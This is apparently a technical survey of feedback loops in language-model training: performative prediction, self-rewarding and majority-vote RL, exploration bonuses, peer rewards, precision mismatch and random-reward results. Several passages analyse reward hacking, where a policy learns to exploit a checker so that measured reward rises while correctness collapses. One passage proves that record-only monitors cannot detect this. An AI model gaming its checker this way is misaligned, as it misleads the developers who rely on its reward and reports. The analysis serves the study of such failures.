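- **Smoothness, β,** limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the weights or the data change.
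- **Strong convexity, γ,** is the least curvature of the loss. A loss with γ above zero is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a larger γ means steeper sides.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to the same stable point from every starting model. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds remove 99.9% of the initial distance.

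Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts 0, every outcome is 1, so retraining moves its prediction to 1. Every outcome is then 0, so the next retraining moves it back to 0, and the cycle repeats. A navigation app could alternate in the same way. If it sends every driver down the clearer of two roads, that road becomes the congested one, and the app switches to the other (adapted from *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026).

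### A one-number example

Suppose a chatbot has one adjustable number, the amount of praise in its replies. People who have never used it prefer an amount of 1, but regular users get used to what they read and come to prefer 1 + ε × the current amount. The developers retrain the chatbot to match its users' preferences, so

next = 1 + ε × current.

With the loss ½(z − θ)², both β and γ equal 1, and the theorem guarantees convergence if ε is less than 1.

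| Round | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| Eventually | 1 | 2 | Grows without limit |

With ε = 0, the target is fixed and the chatbot reaches 1 at once. With ε = 0.5, it settles at 2, twice the amount that people wanted before they used it. The developers would see no sign of this error, because each update is smaller than the last and the chatbot ends up matching its users' new preferences exactly. In general, the stable point is 1/(1 − ε), so a sensitivity of 0.1 gives 1.11 and a sensitivity of 0.9 gives 10.

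With ε = 1.2, the formula gives −5. The chatbot would stay at −5 if it started exactly there, but retraining would move it further from −5 if it started anywhere else.

The value 2 is wrong only by the standard of what people wanted at first. Someone who thinks an assistant should adapt as users' wants change might accept it. Performative prediction doesn't determine which standard is right, because it measures only how well a model fits the data that the model brings about.

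### A stable point can be the worst choice

Even by the theory's own standard, a stable point can be bad. That standard is the performative risk, the average loss of a model on the data it causes:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Retraining doesn't minimise this quantity, because each round treats the current data as fixed. Self-training systems make the same simplification when they treat the model's scores as constants during an update.

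Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk of all. Suppose θ can be anything from −1 to 1, the loss is −θz + ½θ², and using the model makes every data point equal to 0.75θ. For fixed data, the best choice is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the model converges to 0. But substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives

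PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ².

A lower loss is better, so 1 and −1 are the best choices and 0 is the worst. A model that starts at 1 has a loss of −0.25. The loss rises to −0.14 after one round and −0.08 after two, and it keeps rising towards 0. Each round picks the best model for the existing data, which makes the next round's data worse.

In this family of examples, retraining converges to the worst choice whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues had shown a limit on the distance between stable points and the models with the lowest performative risk, but that limit is 1.5 here, too loose to be useful when the true distance is 1. Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how the data respond to the model, then choosing a model with that response in mind.

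The lowest performative risk isn't always desirable either. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 64.3%, because the coin then lands heads 64.3% of the time. But a forecast of 75% has a lower average squared error, although the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A model can therefore reduce its error by making the world more predictable, much as it can increase a user's satisfaction by making the user easier to satisfy.

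### Which assumptions neural networks break

A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in the weights. Swapping two neurons along with their connections gives different weights but the same outputs, so the loss can't have a single lowest point. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) requires strong convexity only in the predictions, which squared error satisfies, but it places a stricter limit on how the data shift. Under these conditions, retraining converges to a single set of predictions, or to a small region around one if the set of functions the network can represent isn't convex.

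Majority voting violates the limit on sensitivity because, when a model is right just under half the time on a two-answer question, a tiny change in its weights can reverse the winning label. He and colleagues' convergence theorem implies that the loop also has two stable points, one where the model is always right and one where it is always wrong, so a guarantee of a single stable point can't apply.

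The theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. This assumption fails when users remember earlier versions of a chatbot. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the environment has a memory.

If the feedback is too strong for the theorem, a stable point may exist but be hard to find. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is then PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A stable mixture, in which the developer picks at random from several models, is easier to reach. Similarly, in fictitious play, the average strategy can settle while the current strategy keeps cycling.

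### Rewarding a model for its own probability

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A penalty discourages the model from changing much in one round. If the penalty has strength 1, the best update squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the 17 × 24 example, the model answers 398 in 50% of attempts, 408 (the correct answer) in 37.5% and 418 in 12.5%. If we treat each final answer as one response, the share of 398 rises to 62% after one round and 76% after two, while the share of 408 falls to 35% and then 24%.

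Fu and colleagues prove a limit on how often the model remains unsure of its favourite response, y*. After T rounds with n samples each, the share of questions on which y* has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1 / (gδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Here κ₀ is the average of 1/π₀(y* | x) over the questions before training, so it equals 2 if the favourite response always has a probability of 50%. The proof assumes that the probability of the favourite never falls below c on any question in any round, and that the logarithm of its probability stays at least g above the runner-up's. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes the ideal update and that the penalty is weak.

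The formula only weakly supports Fu and colleagues' conclusion that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, but because c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so that term is never larger than the 1/√c beside it. Repetition can therefore at most halve the bound, which is stated only up to constant factors.

The assumption about c is also hard to satisfy for long texts. If the most likely next word has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole text has a probability of about 0.00003, so the bound is uninformative unless n is well above 37,000.

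Above all, the theorem concerns confidence, not correctness. A model that becomes certain of 398 satisfies it.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

Developers often try to keep a model's answers varied by adding exploration, which is any term in the reward or training objective that spreads probability over more answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong this term must be for a single question with K possible answers. In their simplest case, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength w pulls the model towards giving all answers equally often.

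If one answer leads with share M and the others are equally common, the two forces balance when

w = (K/(K − 1)) × M(1 − M).

At M = 1/K, where all answers are equally common, this gives w = 1/K. The right-hand side is largest at M = 1/2, where w = K/(4(K − 1)). These two values divide the possible strengths into three regimes. With ten answers, they are:

| Exploration strength | Where training settles |
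|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | One dominant answer, the most common at the start |
| 0.1 to 0.278 | Either outcome, depending on the start |
| Above 0.278 | All answers equally likely |

At a strength of 0.2, the forces balance at 24% and 76%. A leading answer that starts above 24% moves towards 76%, and one that starts below 24% loses its lead. Preventing collapse therefore takes less exploration early in training, before any answer has a large share. Majority-vote rewards need more exploration. With ten answers and 16 samples per vote, the boundaries are 0.363 and 0.766.

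Another exploration method gives each answer a bonus equal to the negative logarithm of its share of the samples, so rarer answers get larger bonuses. Near collapse, a typical group of G samples has one answer that differs from the rest. Its bonus is larger than the common answer's by log(G − 1), while the majority vote gives the common answer a reward that is higher by 1. The rare answer therefore gets the higher total reward if the bonus coefficient is above 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.514 for eight samples.

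This threshold applies if the training procedure adds the bonus before GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. The division magnifies the vote's advantage, so a bonus added afterwards needs a coefficient of about 1.4 to keep the answers varied.

Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's majority answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer by step 200. With a bonus coefficient of 0.6, at most 2% had collapsed when they added the bonus before the division, compared with 62–77% when they added it afterwards.

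| Measure | Before training | Majority vote only | With bonus before the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Problems with a right answer among 32 attempts | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a reward model picks one of 32 attempts | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more right answers among the samples but nearly eliminated the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Even when a reward model picked the best attempt, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. This may be because exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking, as Hwang and Hwang prove, so it can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. Shared weights can change the ranking in a real model, but that effect doesn't inherently favour correct answers.

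### Slowing the target and anchoring it

In the one-number example, suppose the developers move the chatbot only halfway towards its users' current preference each round. The stable point stays the same, because a chatbot that already matches its users' preference doesn't move. With ε = 0.5, the chatbot still settles at 2, and with ε = 1.2 it still diverges, but more slowly.

Slower updates help if the loop overshoots. Suppose users tire of praise, so ε = −1.2. Full updates give 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, and the swings keep growing, but half-updates give 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, which is already close to the stable point.

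Mixing in fixed data moves the stable point. If half the ratings come from people who have never used the chatbot, the rule becomes next = 1 + 0.5ε × current. With ε = 0.5 the chatbot settles at 1.33 instead of 2, and with ε = 1.2 it settles at 2.5 instead of growing without limit. Soft-SVeRL's labelled examples may have anchored its live judge in a similar way.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes combining two methods. Every update of the reward model includes fixed reference data, and the policy learns slowly enough for the reward model to settle first. The claim that this combination converges without collapse is still a conjecture.

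The idea of slowing the target is older than language-model training. In the 2010s, DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games by estimating the future score each move would bring. The target for a move was the points it earned immediately plus a discounted estimate of the future score from the next position. If the network being trained had produced that estimate, every update would have shifted the targets. DQN instead used a target network, a copy of the main network that stayed frozen for many updates before a newer copy replaced it.

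DQN's moving targets could still lead to the right values because they included real points from the game. Suppose every move earns 1 point and each later move counts for 10% less than the one before. The true value is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The update rule is next = 1 + 0.9 × current, the same as for the chatbot with ε = 0.9, and it also converges to 10. For the chatbot, 10 would be far too much praise, but here it is correct. A moving target can therefore settle on a good answer if the stable point of its update rule is the right answer.

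Co-rewarding's slowly updated teacher resembles a target network that changes a little at every step. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a frozen teacher. After training on about 14,000 DAPO problems, Qwen3-8B-Base scored higher with the slow teacher on all eight tests, including 80.6% against 78.0% on MATH-500 and 94.0% against 88.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. The slow teacher's votes could reflect some of what the policy had learned, while the frozen teacher's votes always came from the starting model.

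### A judge frozen for one round at a time

*RemoteZero* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find places in aerial images that suit a request, such as one for an emergency landing site. The model draws a box on the image, the system crops the image to that box with a small margin, and a judge estimates the probability that the crop meets the request. The reward is this probability minus a penalty for very large boxes.

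An outside model served as the judge for the initial training. Each later round used a frozen copy of the previous round's model as the judge, so the target was fixed within a round and changed between rounds. Yao and colleagues counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true region was at least half of the area the two covered together.

| Model | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 48.1% |
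| After round 1 | 63.2% |
| After round 6 | 71.3% |
| Best earlier model, trained on human-drawn boxes | 68.1% |

The last round added only half a point. Progress continued when Yao and colleagues kept doubling the number of training requests, so a shortage of new material probably caused much of the plateau.

The loop worked partly because judging a region is easier than finding one. The starting model found the right region in 43.9% of validation images, but accepted the right region 66.7% of the time when shown it. A judge that accepted everything would score 100% on the second measure, so that figure alone is weak evidence. In a separate check, the judge gave correct boxes an average "yes" probability of 86%, compared with 35% for misplaced ones.

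Without the size penalty, accuracy reached only 65.9%, because larger boxes are more likely to contain something relevant. Even with the penalty, the boxes matched the true regions less precisely overall than those from the model trained on human-drawn boxes.

Yao and colleagues also trained the starting model against five fixed judges, including the starting model itself. Accuracy reached 63–65%, compared with 71.3% after six rounds with updated judges. Updating the judge may explain part of this gap, but the six-round model had probably also trained for longer. Yao and colleagues didn't test a live judge.

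### Rewards from a separately trained peer

In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) train two models at once and reward each for matching the other's majority answer. The models share no weights, but each influences the other's training, so each model still indirectly affects its own target.

Yang and colleagues analyse a question with one right answer, treating all wrong answers as one. When the two models learn at the same rate and start out answering correctly with probabilities p_A and p_B, both end up always right if p_A + p_B is above 1 and always wrong if it is below 1.

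| Model A starts right | Model B starts right | Each learns from its own vote | Each learns from the other's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 70% | 20% | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |

In the first case, B's wrong votes lower A's accuracy, while A's right votes raise B's. B is only 10 points below 50% and A is 20 points above it, so B crosses it first and its majority vote becomes right.

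Yang and colleagues emphasise that having two models learn from each other enlarges the set of starting points from which both become right, but it also enlarges, by the same amount, the set from which both become wrong. In their example, each model is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 20% of the other, and each is stronger on a different half. Learning from each other takes both from 55% to 100%, while learning from their own votes would leave them at 50%. If the figures were 80% and 10%, learning from each other would take both to 0%, and learning from their own votes would still leave them at 50%. For the method to work, the stronger model on each half must therefore be right more often than the weaker one is wrong.

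Yang and colleagues used partners from different model families and trained them on mathematics problems, with the questions reworded for one partner. They averaged the partners' scores on seven tests of mathematics, code and science.

| Model | Before training | Own majority vote | Peer's majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
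| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

The larger benefit was stability. By the end of training, the two larger models scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 with peer votes than with their own, because the runs with their own votes had collapsed. The averages in the table don't reflect that collapse, since the MATH-500 scores reported with them differ by only 2 to 5 points.

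Models seem to gain more from partners that differ from them. At the end of training, the majority answers of two models from the same family agreed on 79.8% of problems. Agreement fell to 68.4% for models from different families and to 60.4% when one of them also saw reworded questions. Across 12 runs, lower agreement was associated with larger gains over self-voting, with a correlation of 0.88. But two different models can still learn the same shortcut. If both answered 0 to every question, each would earn the full reward from the other.

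Qwen2.5-7B also scored higher when its peer kept learning. It averaged 57.4% when it and the weaker Qwen2.5-3B trained each other, compared with 55.8% when the 3B model served only as its teacher.

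## What does a fixed reward guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A fixed reward guarantees only that an answer that earned 1 at the start of training still earns 1 at the end. Some loops with a fixed reward still fail, and some settle on good answers even though their reward changes with the model. How much the guarantee helps depends on whether "stable" means that the reward keeps tracking the task, that the optimisation doesn't break down numerically, or that the model settles on good answers.

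### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

With a fixed checker and exact gradient ascent, the probability that the checker accepts an answer never falls. To work out what this means for correct answers, Moya and colleagues assume that the checker accepts every correct answer. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the model is right with probability p(1 − q).

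Suppose training raises acceptance from 50% to 80%, while errors grow from 10% to 50% of accepted answers.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers (p) | 50% | 80% |
| Errors as a share of accepted answers (q) | 10% | 50% |
| Accepted errors | 5% | 40% |
| Correct answers | 45% | 40% |

The measured reward rises by 30 points while correctness falls by 5. If p and q both rise at a steady rate, correctness first climbs to 46%, so a comparison with true answers early in the run would not reveal the later fall.

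Correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. At the start of the example, q would have to rise by more than 1.8 points for each extra point of acceptance for the loss to exceed the gain. By the end, that threshold has fallen to 0.63 points.

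### What makes the share of errors grow

Moya and colleagues also give a condition for q itself to rise. They divide answers into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in which the weights must move to make that group more likely. Under exact ascent, the share of errors grows if and only if

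(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative. It increases with q because errors contribute to each update in proportion to how often the model produces them. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also tend to favour errors over correct answers.

If a model chooses among three answers, one of each kind, and has a separate adjustable score for each, the condition reduces to 2q > 1. Errors then gain ground only if they already outnumber correct answers, as with majority vote. But a language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so the first term can be positive and errors can spread even if they start out rare. In the sorting example, learning to write programs that run without crashing might raise the probability of the program that deletes duplicates more than that of the correct one.

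In simulations of simple one-step decisions, the change in correctness depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The gap between acceptance and correctness can therefore be very large, but the experiment doesn't show how often such gaps occur, because the researchers had planted the shortcut and trained the starting model to use it some of the time.

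A checker's error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger its errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

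### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that nothing in the record of such a run can show that accepted errors exist. Two runs can have the same model, questions and checker, yet every accepted answer is correct in one while some are wrong in the other because its intended task is stricter. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the two runs' records, including all the answers, rewards and gradients, have the same probability distribution. A monitor that reads only these records must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both runs.

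Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't tell which ones from the record alone. So no automatic correction based only on that record can guarantee fewer errors without risking correct answers. An update that helps if one set of accepted answers is wrong does harm if those answers are correct and the others are wrong.

The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about correctness. A programmer who knows what sorting means has such information, because she can notice when numbers are missing from the sorted lists. Moya and colleagues added such information by auditing accepted answers against the full rules. They used the audits to lower the probability of known errors, after removing the part of the adjustment that would have changed the acceptance rate. Correctness on test prompts reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they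 audited a quarter of them.

### Numerical breakdown with a correct answer key

The program that generates answers and the program that trains the model can assign them different probabilities, even with identical weights. If μ is the first program's distribution and π the second's, the average update is

E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)], with y drawn from μ.

This equals the true gradient only if μ and π are the same, which a fixed reward doesn't ensure.

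In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it already solved in 20–80% of attempts, rewarding it for matching the known answers. A sound algorithm should learn to solve almost all of them. Ordinary GRPO in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, collapsed after reaching 73% accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another. With FP16, an older format, accuracy reached 99%.

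BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. The next number after 1 that it can represent is about 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 for FP16. Small differences between the two programs can therefore cause larger rounding differences in BF16, and these accumulate over a long answer.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the cause more directly by comparing ordinary sampling software with a version whose probabilities exactly matched those of the training software, with everything else unchanged. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the ordinary run deteriorated after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a competition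 score of 0.534.

In these runs the measured reward fell along with performance, so the collapse was visible in the reward curve, which is often not the case when the reward comes from a live majority vote.

### Does the mismatch stay constant?

Researchers disagree about whether rounding is the whole problem. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the mismatch grew during training and rose sharply around when accuracy collapsed, near step 300. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small, which would be surprising if the mismatch were only background noise. Switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse in the paper's own test.

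An earlier warning sign was a jump in the average answer length around step 100, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length makes this upper bound nine times larger. Halving the learning rate at regular intervals after such a jump stabilised training in the two models they tested.

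*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates two sources of mismatch between training and inference. One is numerical and stayed roughly constant in the paper's experiments. The other arises when the sampling program uses old weights while training continues. Each update widens this second mismatch and so biases the next update, which can widen it further. A loop with a fixed reward can therefore still contain harmful feedback.

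A 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on Countdown with several corrections for the mismatch between the model's distribution, π, and the sampler's, μ. Importance weighting multiplies each word's contribution by π/μ, up to a cap. Score centring subtracts the average of ∇ log π under the sampler, which is no longer zero when the two distributions differ. With up-to-date, full-precision sampling, the model scored 46.5%.

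| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Sampler with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance weighting | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues recommend copying the current model weights to the sampler once the importance weights become so uneven that the samples carry less than half their normal information. They also found that numerical error stays constant, but their runs lasted only 40 steps, so this doesn't settle the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues.

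Other fixes depend on the type of model. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one for mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only some parts of the network. The sampler records which parts it used, and the training program uses the same ones.

### How training can stall

Even with a perfect checker, a loop can level off well below 100% accuracy, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Using groups of 64 reduces this to 53% but takes eight times as many samples per problem.

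The model can thus reach a stable point with many problems unsolved. It may still improve on them by learning from easier problems, but the fixed reward does not guarantee this.

Training can also make the model's answers less varied. A checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so the reward does nothing to keep different correct methods in use. If a second correct method replaces the accepted error in the three-answer model, the same calculation shows that the more common method increases its lead over the rarer one until the checker accepts nearly all of the model's answers. This does no harm on that problem, but the rarer method may be the only one that works on another.

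Suppose a model trains on two problems, A and B:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success on A, one attempt | 30% | 60% |
| Success on B, one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average success, one attempt | 16% | 30% |
| Average chance of a success in 64 attempts | 86% | 53% |

The expected reward has almost doubled, as the theory predicts, but the chance of ever solving B has largely disappeared. These averages are pass@1 and pass@64, where pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

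Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured this loss in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The share of training problems that the model got right in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64% over the run, so training increasingly went into problems it could already solve.

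If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, because the chance that 256 attempts all fail is already (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically zero. The training can make single attempts more reliable, but it may also narrow the range of methods that the model uses on other problems.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

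These results bear on a dispute about whether training with a checker gives a model new abilities or only sharpens it, meaning that the model uses its existing abilities more reliably. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that training only sharpens. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, so the untrained model solved more problems when given 64 attempts at each.

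Chen and colleagues reply that a fall in the total can hide real gains. They followed problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, though the model lost a larger number of problems that it had been able to solve. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above its starting level. (Unlike GRPO, a method that gives each wrong answer −1 and subtracts no average can learn from eight failures, by making those answers less likely.)

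The count of newly solvable problems may include some the model could already solve, because 256 failures don't show that success was impossible. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Another 256 attempts by the same model, without any training, would find a solution 23% of the time. The successful intervention is better evidence, though it too might have worked by raising very small probabilities of success.

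The same measurement can even support opposite conclusions. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report that pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) calls a rise in pass@k at large k "expansion". As separate evidence for sharpening, Bangera and Gupta report that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well throughout training.

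The order of training stages may explain some of the conflicting results. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, training with a checker directly after pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first learned from worked solutions to the same questions, training with a checker mostly sharpened the model, making solutions it could already produce more likely. The proposed explanation is that the earlier stage had already taught the model those solutions, leaving less to discover.

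*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested sharpening directly by making a base model favour its own likelier answers. This did not consistently reproduce the trained model's gains on competition problems. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's word choices with the trained model's gave a higher pass@256 than the trained model itself achieved. Loss of variety may therefore be an avoidable side effect of this kind of training.

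Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so there's no sharp line between an ability it lacks and one it almost never uses. For someone who can make only a few attempts, raising a solution's frequency from one attempt in a million to one in two is as good as a new ability. The steady-improvement argument establishes neither a new ability nor an increase of this kind, since it concerns only the average reward.

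### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that improves while training with a fixed checker does so because of the checker. They replaced the checker with a random reward that gave each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content.

A reward set by a fair coin toss is stationary because its odds never change, and the model can't influence the toss. It isn't strictly fixed, since the same answer can earn 1 one time and 0 another. It also carries no information about which answers are right, so the expected reward is 1/2 for every policy and its gradient is zero.

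Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards. Its starting accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the true answer | +29.1 |
| Matching the starting model's majority answer | +27.1 |
| Matching a stored wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | +13.8 |

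Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little from rewards assigned by coin toss or got worse. Rewards based on true answers kept a clear advantage on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose questions were newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that exam by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out a useful habit of writing Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 90%. Making the untrained model begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points. More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain of 21.4 points from training, because accuracy would have risen by only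 11.5 points if every answer had used code and been right 60.9% of the time. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as another habit that training may encourage.

One proposed explanation for how rewarding answers by coin toss could strengthen a model's habit is clipping, a limit on how much GRPO can change a word's probability in one round. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while one with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2. Clipping may therefore favour what the model already tends to do.

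### Disputes over the explanation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved under random rewards, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before its gradients exploded.

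Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are already right. If n_c of a group's G answers are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is n_c(G − n_c)/G. Perfect rewards would have provided exactly that much signal, so on average no useful signal remains. The formula helps explain why stronger models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

Other critics doubt the size or the meaning of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers measured their starting models badly, which exaggerated the gains from training. Shao and colleagues' own tests give this some support, because adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt could greatly improve the untrained model's score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the gains came from memory, because Qwen had seen test questions before and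 training switched it from reasoning to recalling the answers.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers trained copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training.

| Point in original training | Starting accuracy | Mean gain with true answers | Mean gain with random rewards |
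|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | – | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of the next stage, with more specialised data | 13.5% | – | 26.8 points |

The last figure comes mainly from four of the eight runs, which reached 59.0–77.5%. Across 12 copies saved during that later stage, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8.

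To separate the effect of the model from that of its training data, Mao and colleagues trained two copies on the same stored answers and random rewards. The later copy gained 4.5 points on average with one set of answers and 13.7 with another, while the earlier copy gained 0.6 and 2.9. The starting model itself therefore matters, as it did for majority-vote training. It remains unclear how random updates lead to improvement. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to combine knowledge it already has, or just learn a more reliable way of producing answers.

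They also prove that, with independent random rewards, changing the definition of a correct answer would not change the distribution of training runs. The reward therefore carries no hidden information about which answers are correct. A developer would still need an answer key to get the best results reliably, because picking the successful runs requires knowing which answers are right.

Nearly all the improvement in the OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining depended on true answers, while most of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not. A gain under a fixed checker is therefore evidence for the checker only when the same starting model gains much less from random rewards.

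Shafayat and colleagues compared live and stored majority votes using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that can improve without any labels. The early gains are therefore weak evidence about the quality of either kind of label. The later collapse under live votes is stronger evidence, because the same model trained much more stably when the votes were fixed.
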